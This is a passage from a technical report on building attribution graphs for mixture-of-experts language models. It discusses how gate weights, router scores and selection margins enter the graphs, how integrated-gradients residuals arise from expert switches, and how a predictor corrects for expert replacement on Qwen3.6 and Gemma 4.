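| Softmax over all three experts | 0.599, 0.220 | 1.198 | 0.661 | 1.859 |
| Sigmoid of each score | 0.881, 0.731 | 1.762 | 2.193 | 3.955 |
| Sigmoid, then rescaled to sum to one | 0.546, 0.454 | 1.093 | 1.361 | 2.454 |

The contributions add up in every row because frozen weights are constants, regardless of the formula that produced them. But A contributes more than B under the softmax gates and less than B under the sigmoid gates.

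The order of softmax and selection matters only if the model does not rescale the selected weights. A softmax over all experts, followed by rescaling the selected weights to sum to one, gives the same weights as a softmax over the selected experts. Without the rescaling, the weights also depend on the scores of experts that did not run. With a plain sigmoid, each weight depends only on its own expert's score. A frozen graph leaves out any effect that passes through these dependencies.

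Some routers add a balancing bias to each score when they select experts, but compute the gate weights from the scores without it. The builder then has to record which experts were selected, because they may not be the ones with the highest unbiased scores. Suppose that expert 3 in the toy example has a bias of 0.3. The bias raises its selection score from 0.8 to 1.1, so it runs in place of expert 2, but its gate weight is still computed from 0.8. Experts 1 and 3 get weights of 0.769 and 0.231. Using the biased score would wrongly give 0.711 and 0.289. The selection margin has to include the bias, because it measures how close the router came to selecting different experts.

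A model can also multiply an expert's input by the gate weight instead of its output. The weight then moves from the outgoing edges to the incoming ones:

$$A_{s\to(i,m)} = \bar g_i\,a_s\,d_s^{\top}J\,e_{i,m}, \qquad A_{(i,m)\to t} = z_{i,m}\,d_{i,m}^{\top}J\,e_t$$

The transcoder has to train on the scaled input, because that is what the expert receives. For a gated neuron, scaling the input gives quite different results from scaling the output. The neuron in the earlier example had readings of 2 and 1 and an activation of 1.762. A gate weight of 0.5 on the output halves the activation to 0.881. The same weight on the input halves both readings, which reduces the activation to 0.366.

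Gemma 4 adds a further step. According to Xu and colleagues, it multiplies each expert's output by a learned scale $c_i$ and normalises the routed sum:

$$u = \sum_{i\in S} g_i\,c_i\,E_i(x), \qquad y_{routed} = \theta\odot\frac{u}{\rho}, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{\lVert u\rVert^2/d + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\theta$ is a learned weight for each coordinate, $d$ is the length of the vector, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The builder has to record the denominator $\rho$ as well as the gate weights. A feature of expert $i$ then writes $(\bar g_i c_i/\bar\rho)\,z_{i,m}$ times its decoder, with each coordinate multiplied by $\theta$. The recorded $\bar\rho$ should be computed from the real experts' outputs, because inaccurate transcoders would give a sum of a different size.

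The transcoders for the dense Gemma 3 avoid this step by learning the output after normalisation. Per-expert transcoders cannot do this because $\rho$ depends on all eight selected experts. Freezing $\rho$ also hides another form of competition between experts. If two experts write equally long vectors at right angles and one stops writing, the denominator falls by a factor of √2 and the other's contribution grows by 41%, but in the frozen graph that contribution stays the same.

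With so many variants, it is safer to read each gate weight from the running model, at the point where the model applies it, than to recompute it from the scores. A shared expert may also have a gate, whose weight the builder should record too. The builder can check the recorded weights by using them to combine the experts' real outputs, not the transcoders' approximations, and comparing the result with the layer's recorded output. If the graph had a single error node for the whole layer, that node would absorb any mistake in the gate weights, and the edges would still add up.

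### The question a frozen edge answers

B has an attribution of 0.807 in the toy layer's graph, but removing B from the model lowers the target's input by 1.658. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The table shows how much removing each feature lowers the target's input under each of the three ways of handling the router.

| Feature removed | Frozen routing | Fixed selection | Natural routing |
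|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.462 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| B | 0.807 | 0.507 | 1.658 |

For B, the fall is smaller if experts 1 and 2 keep running but their weights can change than if the weights are frozen. Expert 2 no longer contributes any output, but expert 1's weight rises from 0.731 to 0.881, which offsets part of the fall.

The graph's figure for A is even further from the effect of removing it. Without A, expert 1 contributes nothing, but expert 2's weight rises from 0.269 to 0.731, which raises its contribution from 0.807 to 2.193 and replaces nearly all of what A supplied. (Experts 1 and 3 tie for second place, but the choice between them doesn't matter because both write zero to the target.) The graph ranks A above B, but removing B from the model has a far larger effect than removing A. The frozen figure is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the effect of removing a feature,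 and it cannot be relied on even to rank features by importance.

The toy layer exaggerates the problem because it has only three experts and the target depends on nothing else. Xu and colleagues found that expert swaps in two real models retained over 90% of their average effect when later layers had to keep their original expert selections, although the gate weights could still change.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies five things: the number to explain, what stays fixed, which output it concerns, how the model generates that output, and which inputs can receive credit. For an edge in a frozen-routing graph, the number is the target's pre-activation, or its logit if the target is an output token. The output is one next token, generated in a single run of the model.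 Embeddings, features, biases and error terms can receive credit, but router scores cannot. The exact question is:

*Given the expert selections, gate weights, attention patterns and normalisation denominators of the original run, how much of the target's value did this source supply directly?*

Because everything between source and target is linear, the edge weight is also the amount by which the target would fall if the source's output were removed from the target's input and nothing else changed. The weight excludes effects through other features, which appear as paths of several edges. The toy model's 1.462 and 0.807 are contributions along such paths, and they match the effect of removal under frozen routing because the toy model's experts are linear. In a real model, removing one source can push an intermediate feature below its threshold, so the effect along a path may differ from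 the value computed from its edges even with the router frozen.

An attribution graph computed with frozen routing is useful for finding out what information the experts processed and what they wrote to the residual stream. Testing a claim such as "without B, the model would have given a different answer" requires an intervention with the router unfrozen, so that its decisions can change.

### Nguyen's experiment with integrated gradients

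Nguyen also tested how much the router's choices interfere with attributions adding up, using a different method called integrated gradients. This method averages the gradient over small steps along a straight line from a baseline input to the real input. It credits each part of the input with that part's change times its average gradient. For a sufficiently smooth function, the credits add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline.

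This fails when an expert swap occurs on the line. Suppose the baseline for the toy layer is the input without B, and B grows from 0 to 1. The target's input is flat until the swap at 0.8, where it jumps, and then rises smoothly from 2.093 to 2.269. The gradients account for only this last rise, which is 0.176 of the total change of 1.658, so they miss 89% of it. Smaller steps do not help, because the jump has no gradient at any step. If experts 1 and 2 run throughout, the target's input rises smoothly from 1.762 to 2.269, and the gradients account for all of the change.

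Nguyen ran this comparison on OLMoE-1B-7B with 60 questions from Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset. The baseline input had all-zero embeddings, and the attributions were meant to explain the logit of each token in the model's answer. In one condition, the router chose experts again at every step. In the other, it reused the selection from the real input, but the gate weights could still change. Nguyen calls the second condition "frozen", while this report calls it "fixed selection". The residual is the percentage of the total logit change that the attributions do not account for.

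| Steps | Median residual, selection recomputed | Median residual, selection fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

The recomputed residual was 56% with 20 steps, so it rose and then fell as the steps became finer. Values above 100% are possible because a coarse sum can overshoot. Fixing the selection gave a lower residual on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 of them at 200. Nguyen checked the code on a linear model, where it recovered the known attributions almost exactly.

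This is good evidence that changing experts causes most of the failure in OLMoE, but it is less clear why 17% remained. More steps might have reduced the residual further, since it was still falling at 200 steps and the gate weights vary smoothly, so they should not prevent the sums from converging. Convergence was also slow in Steerling-8B, a text-diffusion model, even though its discrete choices stay fixed during attribution. One version of it still had a residual of 13% after 2,048 steps.

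Nguyen also ran pilots on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Mixtral-8x7B. The recomputed residual was again large and irregular, and fixing the selection changed it substantially but did not remove it. Nguyen describes these pilots only in words, and also reports that in some other MoE architectures the residual came close to zero with the selection fixed. How much freezing helps may therefore depend on the gate.

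A transcoder graph does not have this residual because it divides up the values the model computed on one input, rather than following a line between two inputs. With everything in between frozen, a single gradient gives the exact split. However, the graph requires frozen gate weights as well as a fixed selection. For integrated gradients, fixing the selection is enough in principle, because the average over the line handles smoothly changing gate weights.

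Exact sums are also weak evidence that the attributions are useful. In a frozen-routing graph, they show only that the code is right. In Nguyen's tests on OLMoE, removing tokens in order of their attribution affected the output more than removing them in random order for 91% of the answer tokens. The corresponding figure for adding tokens back was 78%. The size of the residual was only weakly related to these results (correlations of −0.26 and −0.22).

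### What current tools support

*circuit-tracer* can build graphs for an MoE model only in the whole-layer form, which needs no routing records. The cross-layer transcoder for gpt-oss-20b is an example. The library has classes for single-layer and cross-layer transcoders, but none that divides a layer by expert. When the library's 2025 paper came out, Neuronpedia computed graphs on demand only for two dense models, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-3 4B.

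The 2025 paper named graphs of MLP neurons as a future addition. Shabalin and Piotrowski have since used the library on dense models with both transcoders and pruned neurons, with up to 100,000 feature nodes per graph. A neuron graph for MoE layers would need the same routing records as a graph built with per-expert transcoders.

Much of the existing code could stay. The library already freezes attention and normalisation, stops the backward pass at MLP outputs, prunes the graph and displays it. To support frozen routing, a developer would have to add the following:

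- **Routing capture.** The model's forward pass has to expose the selection and the gate weights as the layer applies them, along with $\rho$ for Gemma 4. Even with the library's more general second backend, someone has to find the right variables in each architecture.
- **A transcoder class divided by expert.** It would run only the selected experts' encoders and multiply what each feature writes by the gate weight. The simplest way is to use $\bar g_i z_{i,m}$ as the activation for outgoing edges, and keep the unweighted pre-activation for incoming ones.
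- **Nodes for each expert's bias and error.** The graph needs the separate nodes from step 3, not a single error node for the whole layer.
- **Expert labels.** The library identifies a feature by layer, position and index. Numbering all the experts' features in one long list would fit this format, as long as the display can show which expert each belongs to.
- **A choice of routing during interventions.** An experimenter who changes a feature should be able to replay the recorded routing, fix only the selection, or let the router choose again. Nguyen's code shows how to fix the selection: it saves the expert indices from the real input and substitutes them in every later run. Frozen routing requires saving the gate weights too.

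Memory should be manageable, even though the transcoders for all experts together are very large. *circuit-tracer* already keeps decoders on disk and loads them as needed. If a model selects eight experts per token, a ten-token prompt can use at most 80 of the 256 experts in a layer, so the transcoders for the rest would not need to be loaded.

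## Adding router scores as nodes and tracing what drives them

In a graph with frozen routing, the router's decisions are fixed. To find what caused them, one can add the router scores as targets and trace them back to earlier features. Router scores are easier to trace than an MLP's output because the router is linear and needs no transcoder.

### Edges into a router score

The router multiplies the normalised residual stream by one row of weights per expert. With the normalisation denominator frozen, each score is a linear function of the stream, so the usual edge formula applies with the expert's router row $w_i$ in place of an encoder:

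$$A_{s\to r_i} = a_s\,d_s^{\top}J\,w_i, \qquad r_i = b_i + \sum_s A_{s\to r_i}$$

As before, for an embedding or error node, the node's own vector replaces $a_s d_s$. In the toy layer, A adds 2 to expert 1's score and 0.8 to expert 3's, while B adds 1 to expert 2's.

In *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same decomposition to larger components, such as layers, attention heads and whole experts. They divide every component by the root mean square of the full stream, which amounts to freezing the denominator. They also mention that some models compute router scores with a small MLP. These scores are not linear in the stream, so tracing them would need an extra rule for the nonlinearity.

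If the router has no biases, freezing the denominator does not distort the ranking of experts, because the denominator divides every score by the same positive number. Freezing it does affect the gate weights, because scaling up the scores makes their softmax more uneven.

Tracing each score takes one backward pass. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 256 scores in each of 40 layers, or 10,240 per token, so it makes sense to trace only the scores of the experts that matter in the pruned graph and the experts closest to them in score. A graph with whole-layer transcoders can include score nodes too, since the original model still has a router. These nodes then have no outgoing edges, because the transcoders don't use the scores.

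### Why the selection margin is the better target

An expert's score alone does not explain why it ran. Expert 2's score in the toy layer is 1, all of it from B, and A has no edge to it. But expert 2 runs only because its score exceeds expert 3's 0.8, which comes from A. The selection margin includes both:

$$m_{ij} = r_i - r_j, \qquad A_{s\to m_{ij}} = a_s\,d_s^{\top}J\,(w_i - w_j)$$

B adds 1 to the margin of expert 2 over expert 3, and A subtracts 0.8, leaving 0.2. Any balancing biases add another constant term.

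The margin also cancels any contribution that adds the same amount to every score, which Li and colleagues prove has no influence on the selection. Such shared contributions may be large. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026, *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*) trained two MoE models with 1 billion parameters that differed only in how they balanced the load between experts. One used the common auxiliary loss, whose gradient pushes every router row along the input of every token, whether or not the expert was selected. The average cosine similarity between its router rows was 0.57 to 0.63 in the three layers they examined. In the other model, which balanced load with biases, it was 0.13 to 0.32. A feature that points along the rows' common direction raises all the scores, so it would look important for every expert's score even if it hardly affected any margin.

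The builder still has to choose the rival expert. Lasy and colleagues subtract the $k$-th highest score among all the other experts. This is the highest unselected score if the expert is selected and the lowest selected score if it isn't, so the margin is positive exactly when the expert runs.

However, removing a feature can change which expert is the rival, as Lasy and colleagues acknowledge. In the toy layer, expert 1's margin is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, and feature B has no edge to that margin. Yet removing B causes expert 3 to be selected and makes expert 2, with a score of 0, the rival, so expert 1's margin rises to 2. Storing the edges into each expert's score avoids having to choose a rival in advance, because subtracting one expert's edges from another's gives the edges into the margin between them.

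Explaining a small margin also requires accurate upstream nodes. If error nodes contribute 0.5 to a margin of 0.2, the router would have made the opposite choice based on the named features alone, so the graph does not explain the selection.

### Edges from the scores to later targets

While the selection stays the same, the scores affect later features through the gate weights. For a softmax over the selected experts, the derivative is

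$$\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial r_j} = g_i(\delta_{ij} - g_j), \qquad i,j \in S$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Let $c_i$ be what a target reads from expert $i$'s output before weighting, so that the layer contributes $h = \sum_i g_i c_i$. With the contents held constant, the effect of a score on the target is then

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial r_j} = g_j\,(c_j - h)$$

Raising an expert's score raises the target only if that expert's content is above the weighted average. In the toy layer, $c_1 = 2$, $c_2 = 3$ and $h = 2.269$. The target's derivative is −0.197 with respect to expert 1's score and +0.197 with respect to expert 2's. A supplies 2 to expert 1's score, so its path through the gate weights contributes −0.393. B supplies 1 to expert 2's score, so its path contributes +0.197.

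Adding these paths to the frozen graph breaks completeness. The content paths account for the full 2.269, and the gate paths bring the total down to 2.072. In general, the gate paths add the covariance between the experts' scores and contents, weighted by the gate weights. This covariance is negative here because the expert with the higher score has the lower content.

In return, the graph predicts the effects of small changes better. If B's activation rises by 10%, the target rises by 0.107. The frozen edges predict a rise of 0.081, and adding the gate paths brings the prediction to 0.100. The gate paths don't reliably improve predictions for removing a feature. With the selection fixed, removing B lowers the target by 0.507, but adding the gate path raises B's attribution from 0.807 to 1.003, which is further from the actual effect.

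The size of the edge from an individual score node is also partly arbitrary. Adding 10 to both selected scores would leave every gate weight unchanged, but it would raise expert 1's score from 2 to 12 and make its edge six times as large. Contributions traced back to features do not have this problem, because the effects of a shared shift cancel. A single node for the difference between the two selected scores would also avoid it.

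Other gates give different edges. For example, with a softmax over all three experts and no rescaling, expert 3's score has a derivative of −0.336 in the toy layer, because raising it lowers the other two experts' weights. This value doesn't depend on what expert 3 would have output.

A margin between a selected and an unselected expert has no outgoing edge of its own, because an edge cannot represent how the margin affects the output. Changing the margin has no effect until it reaches zero, and then the output jumps.

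### Dividing credit between weight and content

The two parts of the product $g_i E_i$ can share the credit in several ways. The table applies four rules to the toy layer.

| Rule | From A | From B | Left at the router | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All credit to content (frozen routing) | 1.462 | 0.807 | 0 | 2.269 |
| Full derivative of both parts | 1.069 | 1.003 | 0 | 2.072 |
| Half to content, half to weight | 0.731 | 0.403 | 1.134 | 2.269 |
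| Equal weights as the starting point | 0.538 | 1.731 | 0 | 2.269 |

The half rule preserves the total but leaves half of it at the router. That half cannot simply flow back to A and B, because part of each gate weight comes from the softmax itself. The two weights would be 0.5 each even if both scores were zero.

The last rule handles this by starting from equal weights. With both experts weighted 0.5, A contributes 1 and B contributes 1.5, for a total of 2.5. The actual scores then shift weight from expert 2 to expert 1, which lowers the target by 0.231. This shift comes from a score difference of 1, to which A contributes 2 and B contributes −1, so A's share of the change is −0.462 and B's is +0.231. With more than two selected experts, integrated gradients over the scores can divide the change in the same way, starting from all-zero scores and keeping the selection fixed.

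This rule ranks B above A, and so does removing the features from the model. B's 1.731 is close to the target's drop of 1.658 when B is removed under natural routing, but that is a coincidence, since the rule ignores expert 3. The equal-weight starting point is also a convention, and a different starting point would give different numbers.

No published work appears to compare these rules on a real MoE model. Until one does, the safest choice is to keep the frozen graph for content and show the gate paths separately, for example as dashed edges that don't enter the sum.

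### Gradient rules for top-k selection

Training an MoE model raises the same difficulty, because the top-k step has no useful derivative. He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, describe two common solutions. Ordinary fine-tuning sends gradients only through the selected experts:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \approx \sum_{i\in S}\Big(\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial y}\cdot E_i\Big)\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial\theta}$$

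The straight-through rule, which the DenseMixer method uses, extends the sum to all experts. The forward pass still selects only $k$ of them, but the backward pass treats the selection as if it passed every gate weight through unchanged.

The selected-only rule gives the true derivative of the model as long as the selection does not change. The straight-through rule gives the derivative of a different model, in which every expert contributes. In the toy layer, with a softmax over all three experts, this rule assigns expert 3's score a derivative of −0.927. The sign is informative because the target does fall when expert 3 replaces a selected expert, but the size does not measure the effect of any particular change to the real model.

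The straight-through rule also requires the outputs of all experts. Computing them raised the time per training step from 22 to 67 milliseconds in a test by He and colleagues on one layer of Qwen1.5-MoE. The extra time matters less for a single prompt, because each unselected expert runs only once per token. The selected-only rule is the better basis for edges, but the straight-through rule could help find unselected experts worth examining.

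### Which parts of a model drive its routing

Li and colleagues applied their decomposition to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B, using 32-token passages from the C4 web corpus. They measured a component's influence by the variance of its contributions to the scores of a layer's experts, so a component that adds equally to every score has zero influence.

Token embeddings strongly influenced routing in the first two MoE layers of OLMoE, but their influence then fell rapidly. From the fifth layer on, the outputs of earlier MoE layers usually influenced routing more than those of attention layers did. A graph that explains routing therefore needs good nodes for the MoE layers themselves, and poor transcoders in early layers would obscure the causes of routing in later ones.

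A few experts had an unusually large and lasting influence on routing. In OLMoE, for example, Li and colleagues zeroed the contribution of each expert in layer 1 (counting from 0) to later router scores. Removing expert 9's contribution changed the ranks of the selected experts in layers 5, 10 and 15 far more than removing any other expert's. A further ablation showed that expert 9 controls whether expert 14 of layer 4 becomes active, and that the two have a strong influence only together.

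These results have two limitations. First, the variance is measured across experts, not tokens, so a component that writes the same vector on every token could have a high variance. Such a component would act like a fixed bias and could not explain why the router treats two tokens differently. Second, experts' ranks can change without changing which experts are selected, because the same experts can trade places within the top eight. Comparing each component's contribution to the margin with its average over many tokens would address both limitations.

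Li and colleagues also report that many attention heads mainly inhibit experts by lowering their scores. By their own proof, however, lowering every expert's score by the same amount does not affect which experts are selected. To say that the inhibition keeps experts from running, one would first need to find it in the margins between experts' scores.

### Predicting routing from features

Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features from the residual stream instead of whole components. For each expert, they trained a simple classifier on these features to predict whether the expert would run. The table gives the F1 score averaged over experts. F1 combines the share of predicted activations that are correct with the share of actual activations that the classifier finds. The classifiers using neurons (here, coordinates of the residual stream), principal components and SAE features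 all had the same number of active inputs per token.

| Prediction based on | OLMoE, layer 11 | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.564 | 0.296 |
| Current and previous token | 0.633 | 0.356 |
| Neurons | 0.666 | 0.586 |
| Principal components | 0.680 | 0.536 |
| SAE features | 0.740 | 0.730 |

SAE features contain much of the information that determines routing, but it is spread across many features. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, keeping only the strongest feature on each token gave a score of 0.185, keeping 32 gave 0.632, and keeping all 128 gave 0.730. A margin node may therefore have dozens of incoming edges that matter, and a graph pruned for easy reading could lose much of the explanation.

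The result also depends on the quality of the autoencoder. In layer 16, where reconstruction was worst, the score dropped to 0.439, below the neurons' 0.559. The autoencoders also read the stream before the attention sublayer, while the router reads it afterwards, so the features miss whatever attention adds in that layer. This matters because Li and colleagues found that attention in OLMoE usually has its strongest effect on the router of the same layer.

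A feature can predict routing without affecting the router, because it may only accompany the real cause. To choose features for explaining an expert, Lasy and colleagues therefore calculated how much each feature contributed to their routing margin. They preferred features that contributed more on tokens where the expert ran than on other tokens. This worked better than choosing features by how much more active they were on the expert's tokens, or by how closely their decoders matched the expert's router row.

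A language model then turned 45 features per expert into a written description, and a second model used the description to predict where the expert would run. The average F1 score was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, compared with 0.26 for always predicting that the expert runs. The descriptions are informative but far from complete. They also describe an expert's routing in general, so they may omit the main causes of a margin in an attribution graph, which concerns one token.

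Suitable features already exist for two other MoE models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides sparse autoencoders for the residual stream at every layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Each layer has two autoencoders, one with 32,768 features (50 active per token) and one with 131,072 (100 active per token). A feature's contribution to an expert's router score is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector, after normalisation, with that expert's router row. If the features come from before the attention block in the router's layer, that block's output needs a separate term.

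These autoencoders show what information the router received but not which earlier computation produced it, so they cannot replace transcoders in the rest of the graph. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that *Qwen-Scope* covers only the residual stream and relies on proprietary training data. The autoencoders for both MoE models were trained on the base versions, so their features may fit the chat versions less well.

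### Whether routers and experts respond to the same features

If the features that select an expert also drive its neurons, even a graph with frozen routing will contain many of the causes of routing. Ahrac and colleagues give a reason to expect this overlap. When a token goes to an expert, training changes both the expert's router row and its neurons' input weights along the direction of the token's input. The sizes of these updates differ, but both sets of weights accumulate them from the same tokens. Without an auxiliary loss, the token does not change the router rows of unselected experts.

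In OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, selected experts with higher router scores also had stronger neuron responses before the nonlinearity, measured at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. This supports the idea that a whole-layer transcoder can approximate routing by reading the same inputs as the experts' neurons. But the measure was the overall strength of an expert's response, so it does not show that the router and any particular neuron respond to the same feature.

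Ahrac and colleagues also removed the part of the experts' input that lies along their router rows, while keeping the selection and gate weights fixed. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this raised the model's loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median for 32 control directions taken from the same experts' weights. The router direction seems to carry information that the experts use. Some of the difference could also come from how much of the input was removed. Tokens reach an expert when their inputs point along its router row, so removing that direction may take away more of the input than removing a control direction, which would do more damage.

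Another experiment replaced the learned router with running averages of the inputs that each expert received. Tokens went to the experts whose averages they most resembled, with a bias to balance the load. The 1-billion-parameter model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.6%. A router row is therefore roughly a summary of the tokens its expert processes. The summary worked less well when the next token was rare, or when the sixth- and seventh-highest expert scores were close on average across the layers. The loss exceeded a learned router's by 0.044 in the 10% of cases with the closest scores, and by 0.016 in the 10% with the widest gaps. Someone is also most likely to ask why one expert ran and another did not when the scores are close.

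The Gemma 4 experiment by Bistras and Johnson does not trace what led the router to select an expert, but it does show that knowing the expert helps more when a dictionary must predict the expert's output without receiving it as input. In a second version of the experiment, the dictionaries received that output and reconstructed it. Knowing the expert then raised explained variance only from 0.481, with the wide dictionaries assigned by rank, to 0.518, a smaller gain than in the transcoder test described earlier.

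### The parallel with attention scores

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) adds the causes of attention, which were previously missing, to attribution graphs. An attention score multiplies information from two positions, the one that attends and the one it attends to. The researchers write each position's information as a sum of features, a bias and an error, then multiply out the product, so the score becomes a sum over pairs of features. A router score depends on only one position, so it has a term for each feature rather than for each pair.

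Their method explains the scores but not the competition between them, a limitation that also applies to routers. An attention head may attend to one word because the scores of all the others are low. Routing is easier in this respect, because the top-k cut-off identifies the most relevant competing expert. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach to attention by splitting the space in which a head compares positions into a few interpretable parts.

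Kamath and colleagues also had to work out which heads carried each edge. The number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of attention layers, so they placed sparse autoencoder features at every layer to break the routes into single steps. This made edges through MLPs nonlinear. An MoE graph with per-expert transcoders or neurons doesn't need to break up routes this way to identify experts, because every route through an expert passes through a node belonging to that expert.

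Interventions by Kamath and colleagues suggest a useful test for routers. When the word "Aunt" appears again in a text about "Aunt Sally", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally" next. The researchers took the features on the "Sally" token that represent the name of an aunt or uncle and suppressed them only in the attention score computation of selected heads. The information that the heads copied was unchanged, but the model now predicted other typical names for aunts.

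The equivalent for an MoE layer is to remove a feature from the router's input but leave it in the experts' input. In the toy layer, removing B only from the router's input replaces expert 2 with expert 3 and lowers the target by 1.658, the same amount as removing B everywhere. Removing B only from the experts' input lowers the target by 0.807. The two effects overlap because B cannot affect expert 2's output once expert 2 stops running.

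## Estimating what happens when a different expert is selected

The edges into a selection margin show which features led the router to select or exclude an expert, but not how the output would have differed if the router had chosen another expert. In the toy layer, removing B makes the router select expert 3, whose output is not in the graph.

### Why derivatives miss a switch

Gradients treat the selected experts as fixed, as described earlier, and higher derivatives have the same limitation.

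This matters because the usual way to improve a gradient estimate is to add more derivatives. Attribution patching estimates the effect of changing an activation by $\delta$ as the gradient times $\delta$. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for curvature:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

Here $M$ is the output score and $H$ is its matrix of second derivatives. For large changes, a multistep version divides $\delta$ into $K$ equal steps and repeats the estimate at each one. On the dense Llama 3.1 8B, five steps reduced the error of attribution patching by up to 82%. The bound on the remaining error shrinks as $1/K^2$, provided the second derivatives vary smoothly along the path. Softmax, normalisation and the common activation functions meet this condition in ordinary use, but top-k selection doesn't.

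Xu and colleagues set out what the derivatives leave over. Let $f(t)$ be the output score as a change goes from none ($t=0$) to complete ($t=1$), and let $\tau_j$ be the points at which the selection changes. Then

$$f(1)-f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt + \sum_j \big[f(\tau_j^{+}) - f(\tau_j^{-})\big]$$

The integral is the smooth part of the effect, and the sum adds up the jumps. With more steps, the multistep estimate converges to the integral alone, even if the router chooses again at every step. The omitted jumps also cause the residual that Nguyen found with integrated gradients. *ReMoE* (2024) removes the jumps by replacing top-k with a ReLU, so that an expert's weight reaches zero before the expert drops out, but this requires a model trained with that router.

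### B's effect in the toy layer

For the gradual removal of B described earlier, the formula gives one jump between two smooth stretches.

| B's activation | Experts running | Change in the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 0.8 | 1 and 2 | −0.176 |
| At 0.8 | 3 replaces 2 | −1.482 |
| From 0.8 to 0 | 1 and 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **−1.658** |

A second way of splitting the total is easier to measure in a real model. Removing B while experts 1 and 2 keep running lowers the target by 0.507, from 2.269 to 1.762. When the router then chooses again, expert 3 replaces expert 2 and the target falls by a further 1.150, to 0.611. The total drop is 1.658, which differs from the sum of the two parts by 0.001 because of rounding.

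The switch has a smaller effect in the second split because the two splits treat the stretch from 0.8 to 0 differently. If expert 2 keeps running, the target loses about 0.33 over that stretch. With natural routing, expert 2 has already stopped, so this loss does not occur.

Derivatives taken at the original input predict neither the switch to a different expert nor the total effect. The gradient alone predicts a fall of 1.003, and adding the second-order term reduces the predicted fall to 0.368. The second-order estimate is closer to the effect with expert selection held fixed (0.507) but further from the true effect (1.658).

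### A correction built from recorded expert outputs

Xu and colleagues designed a predictor that keeps the second-order estimate and adds a separate estimate for switches. Their interventions replace experts instead of removing features. At one to three chosen layers, one of the experts running on the last token of the prompt gives way to an expert that was not running. Later layers may then select different experts in response. The predictor works as follows:

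1. Treat the replacement as a gradual change from the old expert's output to the new one's, and compute the second-order estimate at the start of that path.
2. Run the unmodified model once. Record the router scores at each layer and the outputs of the candidate experts, including those that the router did not select. Also compute derivatives that link each layer's output to later router scores and to the final answer.
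3. Go through the layers in order. At each router, predict how far the earlier changes have moved the scores, then apply the model's real selection rule to the new scores. If a different expert comes in, its recorded output changes the predicted scores in the layers after it.
4. Repeat step 3 with the original experts held in place at the later layers, while their gate weights still change.
5. Add the difference between the two results to the second-order estimate.

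In symbols, let $r_s$ be the recorded scores at layer $s$, $d_s$ their predicted change, $g_s$ the gate, and $L_s$ its derivative at $r_s$. The superscript $I$ marks the gate with the intervention applied. The recurrence is

$$u_s = g_s^{I}(r_s + d_s) - g_s(r_s) - L_s d_s$$

$$d_t = \sum_{s<t} P_{ts}\,u_s, \qquad S = \sum_s Q_s\,u_s$$

The matrices $P_{ts}$ and $Q_s$ combine the recorded expert outputs with the derivatives from step 2. Subtracting $L_s d_s$ prevents double counting, because those derivatives already include the gate's smooth response. The prediction is

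$$\hat\Delta = \hat\Delta_{\text{second-order}} + S_{\text{natural}} - S_{\text{fixed}}$$

Nothing in it is fitted to measured effects.

The same recipe can be applied to the removal of B. The recorded expert outputs, as the target reads them, are 2, 3 and −4, and the new scores are 2, 0 and 0.8. Natural selection gives 0.611, and fixed selection gives 0.881 × 2 + 0.119 × 3 = 2.119. Adding the difference of −1.508 to the second-order estimate of −0.368 predicts a change of −1.876. The true change is −1.658, so the correction reduces the error from 1.290 to 0.218. It overshoots because it uses expert 2's recorded output of 3, which would be zero without B. Large changes to the experts' inputs would cause the same kind of error in a real model.

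### Accuracy on Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4

Xu and colleagues tested the predictor on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B with 158 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The predictor estimated the change in the gap between the logit of the correct answer and that of its strongest competitor. Each question had 13 interventions, nine of which replaced one expert and four of which replaced two or three. The replaced expert ranked first, fourth or eighth among the eight running, and its replacement came from the 16 highest-scoring experts that were not running.

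The table compares the average error, in logit units, with that of the five-step version of Zhang and Wang's method. The mean effect is the average size of the change itself.

| Model | Questions | Mean effect | Five-step error | Corrected error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | MMLU-Pro | 0.122 | 0.0626 | 0.0250 | 60% |
| Qwen3.6 | SuperGPQA | 0.099 | 0.0500 | 0.0185 | 63% |
| Qwen3.6 | HLE | 0.077 | 0.0327 | 0.0125 | 62% |
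| Gemma 4 | MMLU-Pro | 0.300 | 0.1144 | 0.0602 | 47% |
| Gemma 4 | SuperGPQA | 0.226 | 0.0722 | 0.0412 | 43% |
| Gemma 4 | HLE | 0.276 | 0.0653 | 0.0507 | 22% |

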